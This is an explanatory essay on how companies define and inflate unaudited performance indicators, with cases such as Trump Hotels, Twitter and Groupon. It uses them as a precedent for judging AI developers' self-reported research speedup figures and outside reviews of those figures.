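# Unaudited performance indicators in finance as a precedent for AI speedup figures

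## What are unaudited performance indicators and AI speedup figures?

An unaudited performance indicator is a measure of how well a company is doing that the company defines itself and no auditor checks. Well-known examples are adjusted earnings and active users. Companies publish these figures alongside their official accounts, in press releases and presentations to analysts, and investors rely on them a good deal. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now publish similar figures about their own research, such as the share of their code that AI writes or how many times more code each engineer produces than a few years ago. Accounting researchers have studied the financial figures for years and regulators have tried to regulate them, so it makes sense to ask whether the AI figures will develop in the same way.

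### What an audit covers

Public companies in the United States prepare their financial statements under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), a shared set of rules that cover, for example, when a sale becomes revenue and which costs a company must count. Auditors also follow common rules, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Private Sector*. An auditor is an independent accountant who examines the statements and gives an opinion on whether they are, as a whole, free of material misstatement, meaning errors big enough to matter to someone relying on them. The opinion provides reasonable but not absolute assurance.

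The auditor's opinion covers only the financial statements. If an annual report contains other figures, auditors must read them and consider whether they conflict with the audited numbers, but this is far less work than an audit, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *The Role of Auditors in Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Performance Indicators* (2020). Auditors give no assurance on earnings releases and analyst presentations, where many of the self-chosen figures appear, and typically don't check them. The Center is an affiliate of the American Institute of CPAs and would like auditors to have more of this work, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap, but the gap is real. In *Preventing Audit Extinction*, a speech on the website of the PCAOB, which oversees US auditors, the speaker worried that audits were losing their relevance and listed kinds of information that investors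 increasingly use and no audit covers, starting with companies' self-defined measures.

### One quarter, three numbers

Suppose a company called Tarn runs a recipe app. In one quarter it takes in $40 million from subscribers. It spends $36 million on salaries, servers and advertising, pays its staff another $7 million in shares, and spends $3 million closing an office. GAAP requires Tarn to count all $46 million as costs, so its loss before tax is $6 million.

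Tarn's press release opens with an adjusted profit of $4 million. This is a non-GAAP figure, a profit that a company calculates by leaving out items that GAAP requires it to count. A table further down the release shows how Tarn calculated the $4 million.

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP loss | −6 |
| Add back: pay in shares | +7 |
| Add back: cost of closing an office | +3 |
| Adjusted profit (non-GAAP) | +4 |

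Accountants call each item left out an exclusion and the table a reconciliation. US public companies have had to provide the reconciliation since 2003 under Regulation G. Tarn may never close another office, but it will have the share pay expense every quarter for as long as it pays people that way. Someone forecasting next year's profit therefore has good reason to ignore the cost of the office closure but little reason to ignore the share pay.

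The release also announces a record 12 million monthly users. This is an operating metric, which measures business activity but is not an accounting amount. GAAP has no line item for users, so Tarn has nothing to reconcile the number to. Tarn alone decides whether a person with two accounts counts twice, or whether someone who opened the app once by accident counts. Both the adjusted profit and the user count are key performance indicators (KPIs), a term for any measure that a company presents as showing how well it is doing.

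Nothing in the release is false. An outsider can trace the adjusted profit back to the GAAP loss and argue about each step, but the only source for the user count is Tarn.

Companies can calculate a measure with the same name in different ways. The Center for Audit Quality gives the example of two imaginary companies with the same GAAP net income, $2,450 million, that both report "adjusted EBITDA" (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, with further exclusions). The first reports $3,200 million and the second $3,250 million. Both exclude $30 million of write-downs on fixed assets, but the first also excludes $20 million of acquisition charges, while the second excludes $70 million of legal settlements. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, might accept either figure. In their earnings releases for the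 first quarter of 2020, 94 percent of S&P 500 companies included at least one non-GAAP figure, and the average was six.

### The kinds of AI speedup figure

An AI speedup figure is any number an AI developer publishes about how much of its research and engineering AI does, or how much AI adds to that work. These figures are operating metrics, so they are more like Tarn's user count than its adjusted profit. There are five main kinds, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published examples of at least the first four.

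- Code share is the percentage of a developer's new code that AI wrote. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* it is the share of lines merged into production code that the company can attribute to Claude, more than 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have given 90 percent or more on a looser count that takes in scripts and experimental code.
- Output per engineer is the amount of code, or number of code changes, per engineer, as a multiple of an earlier period. Anthropic uses lines merged per engineer per day, and reported eight times the 2024 level.
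- Self-estimated speedup is the factor by which staff say AI makes them faster at their own work. Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI at all. The median answer was about four times as much.
- The share of research work led by AI is the percentage of research and development tasks in which AI takes the lead and people mostly supervise.
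- Pace of progress is how fast a developer's models improve, compared with an earlier period.

The fourth kind needs the most judgement to compute. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described how Anthropic calculated its figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how much AI took part in each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the result on a scale from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. So the 26 percent that Anthropic reported for August 2026 rests on Claude's assessment of Claude's work. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but the assessment lacked the independence that an auditor must have from a client.

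Outsiders can estimate the pace of AI progress without the developer's help by scoring public models. Epoch AI, the research organisation that devised the AL0 to AL5 scale, found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two.

These five figures measure different quantities. AI can write a very large share of the code while engineers gain little, because it makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have written. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in a post that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90 percent of the code would be less than twice as productive. Faster engineers also don't speed up research as a whole by the same factor, because the steps that don't get faster limit the overall pace. Anthropic found that once people were producing more code, human review became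 a bottleneck.

Nobody really knows how much faster staff would have to work for models to improve twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times, and disputes an estimate from Anthropic that would put the answer at around 40 times. There is therefore no accepted way to convert the results of a staff survey into a pace of progress.

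### Who reads them

Investors are the most obvious audience for AI speedup figures. Fortune (2026) reported the share of Anthropic's code written by AI and its output per engineer when the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public. The figures can also attract customers and recruits. A developer that sells a coding assistant can advertise it by reporting that its own engineers no longer write code by hand. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to share strong benchmark results for marketing and recruiting, while weak results might go unreported. They also think some companies would publish flattering staff surveys for the same purposes.

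Safety evaluators read the figures for a different reason: if AI is speeding up the development of more AI, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. A large speedup figure may therefore alarm evaluators even if it pleases investors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that relied partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey was little evidence about the level of risk. The sample and the framing of the questions were both problems, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July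 models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The closest thing so far to an outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, with access to internal data and about 15 interviews, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. This was much more scrutiny than any auditor gives a user count, but it wasn't an audit, because METR had no agreed standard to test the company against and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

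Governments need AI speedup figures to decide what developers must report and how much human involvement to require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists governments, the public and third parties as intended readers. It also describes a plan to place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor the figures.

### The argument from precedent

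The argument is that AI speedup figures will follow the same path as unaudited performance indicators in finance. This is so loose that it would be hard to prove wrong, so it is better to split it into three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

The first is inflation, which means that the figure overstates what readers take it to measure. A company can do the arithmetic correctly and still publish an inflated figure if readers conclude more from the number than it supports. For earnings, researchers can check whether the costs that a company excluded come back. Thomas Lopez and three co-authors describe such a test in *Do Non-GAAP Expense Exclusions Mislead Investors?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They selected companies that had missed analysts' forecasts on GAAP earnings and beaten them only after excluding costs, then examined whether those costs persisted and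 how the companies performed over the next four quarters. If the costs had gone away, the companies would have been right to exclude them.

The equivalent for AI is to compare the published multiple with some measure of finished research. An eightfold rise in code with a far smaller rise in useful results would be evidence of inflation, at least if readers had taken the eightfold figure for a productivity gain. Outside measurements that were repeatedly close to the published figure would be evidence against inflation, as would signs that readers already discount the figure. They may already do so, since Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

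Redefinition is a change in the measure, its scope or its baseline. Suppose Tarn's user count falls next quarter and Tarn starts to include people who open its marketing emails. Tarn keeps its record, and nobody outside can see the fall unless Tarn recalculates the earlier quarters. According to the Center for Audit Quality, the SEC's position on non-GAAP figures is that a company should describe any change of method, explain the reason and show the effect on earlier periods. If an AI developer kept one definition for years, that would be evidence against this second claim. If it changed the definition and restated the old figures, it would still have redefined the measure, but readers would have lost much less information. A change of measure doesn't by itself show an intent to mislead. Code share can't go above 100 percent, so a developer close to that limit has to find another measure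 if it wants to report anything new.

Standardization means that companies adopt a common definition. GAAP is fully standardized. Non-GAAP earnings are only partly standardized, since companies must show their working but can still choose what to exclude. For AI speedup figures, evidence of standardization would be rival developers reporting the same measure under the same rules, ideally with someone outside able to check. There are some starting points. Anthropic borrowed its grading scale from Epoch AI, and Chan and colleagues have proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. But proposing metrics doesn't mean developers will adopt them. The third claim will have failed if, some years from now, each developer is still publishing its own measure on its own terms or has stopped publishing.

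None of the three requires dishonesty. Tarn's managers know that the office is shut and the cost is in the past, and knowing this also helps an investor predict next quarter's profit. *How audit committees can evaluate non-GAAP measures* (FM magazine, 2016) reports that Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that year that non-GAAP measures can give a clearer picture of a company's results, though she added a caution. Analysts ask for these figures, and managers often use them to run the business.

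Readers who distrust an AI speedup figure also have fewer alternatives. An investor who distrusts Tarn's adjusted profit can look at the GAAP loss, but no official account records how much of a laboratory's research AI does, and public benchmarks don't measure it either. A commenter on the Redwood Research post about code share thought the number worth tracking because it helps show how close research is to automation and how prone Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is to hype.

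## Do companies choose earnings measures to inform investors or to flatter themselves?

Accounting researchers have two explanations for why companies publish non-GAAP earnings. The informative explanation is that managers leave out items that have little bearing on the future, such as the cost of closing an office, so the remaining figure is a better guide to what the business normally earns. The opportunistic explanation is that managers leave out whatever they must to report a good quarter. In an example from *Assessing the relative informativeness and permanence of pro forma earnings* (Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues, 2003), Waste Management missed analysts' forecasts by two cents a share under GAAP, but beat them by a penny after excluding the cost of painting its trucks, which is presumably a recurring expense.

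The argument intensified around 2001 because the adjustments had become so large. Companies then usually called the adjusted figures "pro forma" earnings. Bradshaw and Sloan (2002) compared GAAP earnings with "Street" earnings, the adjusted figure that analysts forecast and data services record. *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman, 2003) reports their finding that the gap had widened steadily since 1985 and that Street earnings were 17 to 21 percent higher by the last quarter of 1997. It also cites a Wall Street Journal count from the second quarter of 2001, when 300 of the S&P 500 companies excluded some expenses and the exclusions made up 60 cents of every dollar of their adjusted earnings.

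Large exclusions don't show which account is right, though. Most one-off items are costs, and a manager will leave those out whether the aim is to inform investors or to look good. One-off gains are more revealing, because a manager who wants to inform investors would leave them out too, while one who wants to look good would be tempted to keep them in.

### The Trump Hotels case

In January 2002 the SEC settled a case against Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts over such a gain. It was the agency's first case over pro forma reporting, according to CNN/Money's *SEC cites Trump Hotels* (2002). The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, Inc* (2002), sets out the facts.

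In October 1999 the company announced a third-quarter profit of $14.0 million, or $0.63 a share, "before a one-time Trump World's Fair charge". The charge was $81.4 million for closing the World's Fair casino. The company pointed out that $0.63 beat the analysts' forecast of $0.54.

It didn't mention that the $14.0 million included a one-time gain. In September a restaurant, the All Star Cafe, had given up its lease in the company's Taj Mahal casino and left its fixtures and improvements behind. An independent appraiser valued them at $17.2 million, and the company's auditor advised it to record that amount as operating income. This complied with GAAP, but the gain had nothing to do with how well the casinos were running.

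| Third quarter | Net income ($ million) | Per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 under GAAP, counting both charge and gain | −67.4 | −$3.04 |
| 1999 as announced, without the charge but with the gain | 14.0 | $0.63 |
| 1999 without the charge or the gain | 3.0 | $0.14 |
| 1998 | 5.3 | $0.24 |
| Analysts' forecast for 1999 | | $0.54 |

The company reported a good quarter only because it treated the two one-time items differently. Treating them alike would have produced either a huge loss or a profit well below both the forecast and the previous year's. The gain had a smaller effect on revenue, which rose from $397 million to $403 million with the gain and fell to $386 million without it.

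Every number in the announcement was correct, and the financial data included the GAAP loss. The chief executive credited the results to higher margins, lower marketing costs and more cash sales outside the casino. All three had improved, but without the gain, margins rose by only 0.4 percent, marketing costs fell by about 1 percent and non-gaming revenue grew by about 2.25 percent. The SEC called the chief executive's explanation "nominally true" but misleading in context.

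It reasoned that when a company reports profit "before" a one-time charge, people reasonably assume that it has taken out the other important one-time items as well. The comparison with analysts' forecasts strengthened that impression, because those forecasts were for the earnings of the continuing business. The company had also just switched to a shorter format, modeled on some competitors' releases, that gave revenue as a single line for each casino. The old format had a line for "other" revenue, where the gain would have appeared.

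A reconciliation wouldn't have exposed the gain either, because both the GAAP figure and the company's own figure included it. The reconciliation would have needed only one line, adding $81.4 million to a loss of $67.4 million to get a profit of $14.0 million. Even since reconciliations became compulsory, many companies have still left out a figure for earnings without one-time gains. *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Following Regulation G* reports that 88.5 percent of managers with such gains from lawsuits and insurance mentioned the gain in their earnings announcement, but only 34 percent gave a figure for earnings per share without it.

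Analysts caught the problem at Trump Hotels, but not immediately. The shares rose 7.8 percent on the day of the announcement, and analysts at Deutsche Banc Alex Brown attributed the result to better margins and raised their estimate for the year. Other analysts were already calling the company to ask where the revenue had come from. Three days after the announcement, the Deutsche analysts reported that about $0.47 of the $0.63 was an accounting gain and cut their estimate from a loss of $1.17 a share to a loss of $1.64. The shares fell about 6 percent that day.

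The SEC found that Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts had misled investors knowingly or recklessly. The company settled without admitting or denying this and paid no fine. It said that it had failed to "break out" a one-time item and had promptly corrected the omission.

When a company reports a selective figure, readers have to guess how it chose that figure. An AI developer would create the same problem by publishing the speedup of its fastest team if readers took that team to be typical.

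### Do the excluded costs come back?

One case can't show how common this is. To study thousands of companies without having to know managers' motives, researchers usually check whether the excluded costs recur. The size of a true one-off cost shouldn't help predict a company's later earnings or cash flow. So if companies with large exclusions reliably go on to earn less cash, some of those costs were part of running the business.

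Doyle and colleagues ran this test on 143,462 company-quarters (one company's results for one quarter) from 1988 to 1999. They estimated an equation of this form:

future cash flow = a + b × adjusted earnings + c × exclusions + controls

The controls were sales growth, since growing companies use up cash, and accruals, the gap between a quarter's earnings and its cash flow. If the exclusions were irrelevant to the future, c would be zero. If the excluded costs recurred as regularly as the rest of earnings, c would be about as large as b but negative.

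The answer was between the two. A dollar of adjusted earnings in one quarter went with $7.90 more cash from operations over the next three years, while a dollar of exclusions went with $3.33 less. These amounts can exceed a dollar because they add up cash over twelve quarters. So a dollar of exclusions predicted a change in cash over 40 percent as large as a dollar of adjusted earnings did, even though companies were asking investors to look at adjusted earnings instead.

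The average combines two very different groups of exclusions. Some were "special items", such as restructuring charges, which the financial database Compustat classes as unusual or nonrecurring. These had almost no relation to later cash flow, just as managers claimed. But each dollar of the other exclusions was associated with $6.42 less later cash flow, so those costs recurred almost as reliably as the adjusted earnings themselves.

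AT&T's results for the last quarter of 2001 illustrate the split. The company lost 39 cents a share under GAAP and reported an adjusted profit of 5 cents, a penny above the forecast. Of the 44 cents it excluded, 18 cents were special items, mostly severance pay. The other 26 cents included losses on investments and asset sales and a large amount the company described only as "other". The GAAP income statement was on page 17 of the press release.

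Doyle and colleagues also found that investors marked down companies' shares a little for large exclusions when the results came out, but not nearly enough. Buying the tenth of companies with the lowest "other" exclusions and betting against the tenth with the highest would have earned an average of 29.9 percent over the following three years. The strategy would have made money for 10 of the 11 possible starting years.

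This is strong evidence that many excluded costs mattered, but analysts rather than managers may have chosen some of the exclusions. Doyle and colleagues took earnings per share from I/B/E/S, a service that tracks analysts' forecasts, instead of from press releases, and treated any difference from GAAP as the company's exclusion. They checked 50 press releases and found the I/B/E/S figure prominently displayed in 48. But Bhattacharya and colleagues, who did read press releases, estimated that only about 11 percent of the companies in I/B/E/S published a non-GAAP figure at all, and found that managers' own figures were on average higher than the ones in the database.

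The result of a test also depends on which outcome it uses. Tarn's share pay recurs every quarter but uses no cash, since existing shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company. A test on cash flow could therefore miss this expense, while a test on later earnings would catch it. Neither test can establish intent. Doyle and colleagues state that their results hold however the exclusions came about, and a manager may sincerely believe that this year's reorganization is the last.

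For AI speedup figures there is no audited outcome, comparable to cash flow, to run such a test against.

### Just enough to beat the forecast

If managers exclude costs to look good, they should do it most when it helps them meet analysts' forecasts, the most visible benchmark in finance. Bhattacharya and colleagues collected 1,149 press releases from 1998 to 2000 that gave earnings per share both on the company's own measure and under GAAP. The companies' own figures met or beat the average forecast in 80.1 percent of cases, compared with 38.7 percent for GAAP operating earnings.

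Part of that gap arises because analysts often leave some costs out of their forecasts. Comparing such a forecast with GAAP earnings, which include those costs, will produce misses even when no company is manipulating its results. The figures are better evidence that exclusions often decide whether a company appears to succeed than that managers chose the exclusions for that reason.

In *Earnings Informativeness and Strategic Disclosure*, Lougee and Marquardt (2004) used 249 press releases from 1997 to 1999 to study which companies publish adjusted earnings. Companies were more likely to do so when their GAAP earnings were a poor guide for investors, as we would expect if they wanted to inform. But the choice also depended on whether GAAP earnings were above or below expectations, which suggests that managers cared how the quarter looked. Investors found the adjusted figures more useful when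 GAAP earnings were uninformative or when managers had no such strategic motive. Tests of whether the adjusted figures predicted later profits gave mixed results.

Black and Christensen (2009), in *US Managers' Use of ‘Pro Forma’ Adjustments to Meet Strategic Earnings Targets*, examined what companies excluded when they missed a target under GAAP but met it on adjusted earnings. The targets were the analysts' forecast and an operating profit, according to a later summary by Black, Christensen and colleagues in *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?* Besides one-time items such as restructuring, managers often excluded depreciation, research and development, and stock-based pay. It is hard to call any of these costs unusual, since a company that does research one year, for example, generally plans to continue it the next.

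They also found that companies that published adjusted earnings only occasionally were more likely to reach a target this way than companies that did so regularly. Consistency is therefore a useful sign, but companies showed little of it early on. *Empirical Evidence on Recent Trends in Pro Forma Reporting* (Bhattacharya, Black and colleagues, 2004) found that companies usually didn't exclude the same items in later announcements.

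The test that Thomas Lopez and his co-authors described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is the cleanest version because it compares GAAP earnings with a GAAP forecast and adjusted earnings with an adjusted forecast. Suppose a company earns $1.00 a share under GAAP when analysts expected $1.10. It excludes 30 cents of costs and reports adjusted earnings of $1.30. If analysts had expected exclusions of 30 cents, their adjusted forecast would be $1.40 and the company would still miss by 10 cents. If they had expected only 10 cents, their adjusted forecast would be $1.20, and the 20 cents of unexpected exclusions would turn the 10-cent miss into a 10-cent beat.

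Lopez and his co-authors found this pattern in 13 percent of their sample. The costs these companies excluded recurred as persistently as ordinary operating expenses. Over the next four quarters, the companies performed about as badly as those that had openly missed their forecasts. Yet when they announced their results, the market had treated them more like companies that had really beaten the forecast.

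### What investors learn from the figures

There is also good evidence that companies choose earnings measures to inform investors. Bhattacharya and colleagues used the same 1,149 press releases to compare how share prices and analysts responded to adjusted and GAAP earnings. Share prices moved more closely with the adjusted figures, and analysts relied on them more when revising forecasts for the next quarter. Investors were not wholly uncritical, since they gave less weight to an adjusted figure that met the forecast when GAAP earnings had missed it. But they gave full weight to an adjusted profit that replaced a GAAP loss, while analysts were more cautious about such profits.

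Investor reactions like these can't settle the question, because misled investors react too. *Non-GAAP Earnings Disclosure in Loss Firms* (Leung and Veenman, 2018) examined the later performance of companies with GAAP losses, where one might expect the worst abuses. These companies' adjusted earnings were highly predictive of future performance, and the excluded expenses were not. By the persistence test, then, managers had mostly excluded the right expenses. This makes sense if a GAAP loss often reflects a one-off event and so is a poor basis for a forecast.

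Even the idea that investors prefer adjusted earnings to GAAP earnings may rest on a statistical misreading. More than 250 papers have cited it, as Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2025) note in *Do we really know what we think we know about investors' reliance*. Their objection is mostly algebra. Call GAAP earnings G, adjusted earnings N and exclusions X. Then N = G + X, so any two of them determine the third. Early studies estimated something like this, with each figure measured as a surprise relative to what investors expected:

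price reaction = a × G + b × N

They found that b was larger than a and concluded that investors cared more about N. But b measures the reaction when N rises and G stays the same, which is possible only if managers exclude more costs. The coefficient a measures the reaction when G rises and N doesn't, because managers excluded the extra income. When an ordinary item raises both figures by a dollar, the reaction is a + b. A small a therefore shows only that investors care little about the items managers exclude, presumably because they usually agree with the managers' decisions to exclude them.

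Christensen and colleagues estimated these effects for 2003 to 2020 and found that investors reacted most to items that counted in both figures. Investors appeared to read the two together. For 6.7 percent of companies, *a* was negative, and the researchers suggest that investors may have thought some of these companies' exclusions were too aggressive.

Adjusted earnings figures may sway nonprofessional investors more than analysts. In an experiment by Frederickson and Miller (2004), some participants saw only GAAP earnings and others also saw a higher adjusted figure. Analysts valued the company the same either way, but nonprofessional investors gave it a higher share price when they saw both figures. The announcement seemed more favorable to them, and they were then willing to pay more for the same earnings. They hadn't substituted the higher figure into their valuation.

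### Why both accounts can be right

An average over thousands of companies can favor adjusted earnings even if one result in eight conceals a missed forecast, so the two findings are compatible. The other seven results aren't necessarily good disclosure, since a company can exclude ordinary costs without turning a miss into a beat. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from asking whether "non-GAAP earnings" as a whole are good or bad, when the exclusions differ so much.

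A single press release can contain both kinds, as Tarn's did with its office closure and its share pay. *A Rating System to Evaluate Non-GAAP Exclusion Quality* (Dechow, Loh and Wang, 2022) rates each exclusion from 1 to 5 and weights the ratings by the size of the exclusion. With invented ratings of 2 for Tarn's share pay and 4 for its office closure, the company's overall score would be (7 × 2 + 3 × 4) ÷ 10, or 2.6. The average for S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2017 was 2.7. Companies with lower scores were more likely to have beaten a forecast only by excluding more than analysts thought appropriate.

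*Changing Non GAAP Landscape* reports that the costs companies exclude from adjusted earnings became more persistent over a recent decade, which weakens the claim that they are one-offs. Adjusted earnings were still considerably more persistent than the exclusions, so they carried useful information about the core business.

*Non GAAP Reporting and Investment* (2021) models both motives: managers can use adjusted earnings to exclude temporary items, but also to hide poor investments. It estimates that the distortion costs the average company just under 1 percent of its value. That is a lot of money across a stock market, but less than one would expect if the figures were mostly worthless.

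It is reasonably well established that adjusted earnings are informative on average and that a minority of companies use them to make a bad quarter look good. The size of that minority depends on what counts as misuse. Nobody can observe intent directly, but there are grounds for suspicion when a company excludes recurring costs, changes its list of exclusions or narrowly beats a forecast.

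## What happens when companies define their own user and business metrics?

Most operating metrics, unlike adjusted earnings, have no GAAP figure to compare them with. The SEC prescribes in detail how oil companies measure their proved reserves, but not how an app company counts its users or how a retailer measures growth at its existing stores. CFA Institute has called such measures the "forgotten middle" of company reporting, because regulators and standard setters concentrated on non-GAAP earnings and sustainability figures and largely passed over the metrics in between. The SEC did, however, issue guidance on metrics in 2020.

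### Do operating metrics tell investors anything?

In the late 1990s most internet companies had no profits, so investors turned to web traffic to value them. Trueman, Wong and Zhang (2000), in *The eyeballs have it*, found no significant link between these companies' net income and their share prices. Gross profit did help explain prices, and in most cases so did the number of visitors and page views.

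Internet shares then lost about 45 percent of their value between February and May 2000, and some analysts declared that traffic no longer mattered. Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, tested that claim on companies that sold to consumers. They reduced a long list of traffic statistics to three: reach (the share of web users who visit a site), stickiness (how long they stay) and loyalty (how often they come back). All three helped to explain share prices in both 1999 and 2000. However, investors in 1999 also valued spending on marketing and product development as an asset that would pay off later, and they stopped doing so after the crash.

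These results support self-defined metrics less than they appear to. Demers and Lev took their traffic data from Nielsen/NetRatings, an outside firm, so the companies weren't counting their own visitors. A link with share prices during a bubble is also weak evidence that a metric is useful.

The broadest study of metrics in more ordinary businesses is by Givoly, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Key performance indicators as supplements to earnings*. They collected 28 KPIs from 659 companies in four industries (airlines, oil and gas, pharmaceuticals and retail) and measured how far each result differed from analysts' forecasts. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

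share return over three days = a + b × KPI surprise + c × earnings surprise + d × revenue surprise

To calculate the KPI surprise, they averaged the three metrics that analysts followed most in each industry. They then sorted companies into thirds by each kind of surprise. Companies in the top third for KPI surprises had returns 2.7 percentage points higher than those in the bottom third, after allowing for earnings and revenue. The equivalent gap was 5.4 points for earnings surprises and 2.2 for revenue surprises. So news about operating metrics moved share prices about half as much as news about earnings, and slightly more than news about revenue.

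That result is respectable, but it varies by metric. Individually, only 8 of the 28 metrics added anything significant beyond earnings and revenue, and there was no significant effect in the pharmaceutical industry. The sample also leaves out metrics that analysts rarely forecast, which are probably the less useful ones.

### A metric with many definitions

Givoly and colleagues then read more than 1,300 annual reports to see how retailers calculated one metric, same-store sales growth. It measures growth only at stores that have been open for some minimum time, so that a chain can't appear healthy just by opening new branches. The minimum varied from 12 to 24 months, which matters because young stores usually grow faster than old ones.

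Suppose a chain's older stores had sales of $100 million both last June and this June, while sales at stores that opened between 13 and 17 months ago rose from $10 million to $13 million. Same-store sales grew 2.7 percent, from $110 million to $113 million, if the chain counts stores open for at least 12 months, but didn't grow if it counts only those open for at least 18.

In 14 percent of the company-quarters in the sample, the retailer gave no details of its calculation. In about 10 percent of the rest, the retailer had changed its calculation since the previous year. Both problems made the metric less useful. When a retailer didn't explain its calculation, the gap in returns between good and bad surprises shrank from 4.8 percentage points to 1.4. When a retailer changed its calculation, share prices reacted as strongly as ever, but analysts almost stopped using the surprise to revise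 their earnings forecasts for the next quarter. Analysts may have noticed the changes while the wider market didn't, but that reading is tentative because the sample covers one metric in one industry.

### Four ways to raise a metric

Suppose Tarn, the recipe app, gets stuck at 12 million monthly users. Its managers have at least four ways to report something better.

- They can choose a more favorable measure, such as the number of recipes saved, which is still growing.
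- They can widen what counts as a user to include anyone who sees a Tarn recipe on another website.
- They can move the baseline, comparing this quarter with last summer, when few people were cooking, instead of with the previous quarter.
- They can change behavior to raise the number, for instance by sending so many notifications that people open the app just to get rid of them.

Switching measures, widening the count and moving the baseline change only what Tarn reports, so an outsider who knows the old and new definitions can, in principle, correct for them. Because the notifications change what users do, Tarn's count would still be accurate, and an auditor who checked every login would find no errors.

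The SEC has already taken action against companies that widened what a metric counts. Givoly and colleagues mention two web hosting and email marketing companies that it pursued in 2018 for changing their definition of a "paying subscriber", which inflated their subscriber growth. However, real cases often mix the mechanisms.

### Twitter's user counts

Twitter originally reported to investors its monthly active users, their timeline views, and the ratio between the two. In November 2014, according to the law firm Goodwin, it announced that it would stop measuring timeline views and focus on daily active users and the ratio of daily to monthly users. The change seemed sensible, since someone who visits every day sees far more advertising than someone who visits once a month.

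Twitter's shareholders sued the company in 2016. Their complaint, as summarized by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, alleged that by early 2015 managers were using daily active users (DAU) as their main internal measure of engagement, and that the trend was flat or declining. It also alleged that the company hid this while projecting that it would reach 550 million monthly users. In 2017 Judge Jon Tigar let the case go ahead. *Case Against Twitter Proceeds Into Discovery*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Bleichmar Fonti & Auld (2017), quotes his reasoning that executives had stressed the importance of daily use and described engagement as positive "without disclosing adverse DAU trends". AP's *Twitter to pay $809.5 million to settle shareholder lawsuit* reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing.

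The case never reached a verdict, so the allegations were never proven. But the theory that survived matters to anyone who publishes metrics, because the shareholders didn't need to show that the monthly count was wrong. They argued that Twitter had a better measure, knew it looked bad, and discussed engagement without disclosing it.

In 2019, after its count of monthly users had fallen for three quarters in a row, Twitter replaced it with "monetizable daily active users", which counted accounts that logged in or otherwise identified themselves and used a version of Twitter that could show them ads. The new count was much smaller, but it was growing. The change favored Twitter, but it was also defensible because the new measure was closer to what advertisers pay for.

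Twitter then miscounted it. In March 2019 the company began letting people link several accounts and switch between them. Whenever someone used their main account, Twitter counted all the linked accounts as active too. Search Engine Journal reports that this inflated each quarter's count by between 1.4 million and 1.9 million users until the end of 2021. Twitter corrected the figures in April 2022 and published them next to the old ones (Campaign Asia, 2022).

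The overcount was small, less than 1 percent of the 229 million daily users that Twitter reported for early 2022, and nothing suggests that it was deliberate, but it lasted three years. Marketing-Interactive's *Twitter admits to overstating user numbers for 3 years* notes that the company had disclosed an earlier miscount in 2017, which had also gone on for more than three years. No outsider had the data to catch either error. SEC staff later asked Twitter why it didn't consider the more recent one a material weakness, meaning a serious flaw in the internal checks on its reporting, according to Nelson (2022), in *Twitter ‘bot’ staff comment letter dialogue published on EDGAR*.

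The same problem affected estimates of how many accounts were genuine. Twitter used an internal review of a sample to estimate that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5 percent of its monetizable daily users. Elon Musk disputed the estimate when he tried to get out of his $44 billion deal to buy the company, but only Twitter was in a position to measure the figure. *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reproduces Twitter's reply to him.

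### Groupon's marketing costs

Groupon, which sold discount vouchers, filed to go public in 2011. Its S-1 featured a profit figure called "adjusted consolidated segment operating income", or adjusted CSOI. According to Lee and Curatola (2017), in *Does the Content of Pro Forma Earnings Influence Nonprofessional Investors?*, Groupon left out the cost of online marketing and much of what it spent on acquiring customers, in addition to the usual exclusions. Groupon justified this by saying the measure excluded costs that were non-cash or "otherwise not indicative of future operating expenses".

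A young company had an obvious incentive to leave out these costs, because doing so turned a loss into a profit. Black and Christensen had found that adjusted earnings did this in only 13.5 percent of the announcements they studied.

One argument for the exclusion was that if a customer who signs up today keeps buying vouchers for years, the cost of finding that customer is more like an investment than a running expense, and will fall once the company has enough customers. Investors in internet companies had reasoned similarly in 1999. But Groupon had to keep finding customers in order to grow, and nobody outside the company could know how long the existing ones would stay.

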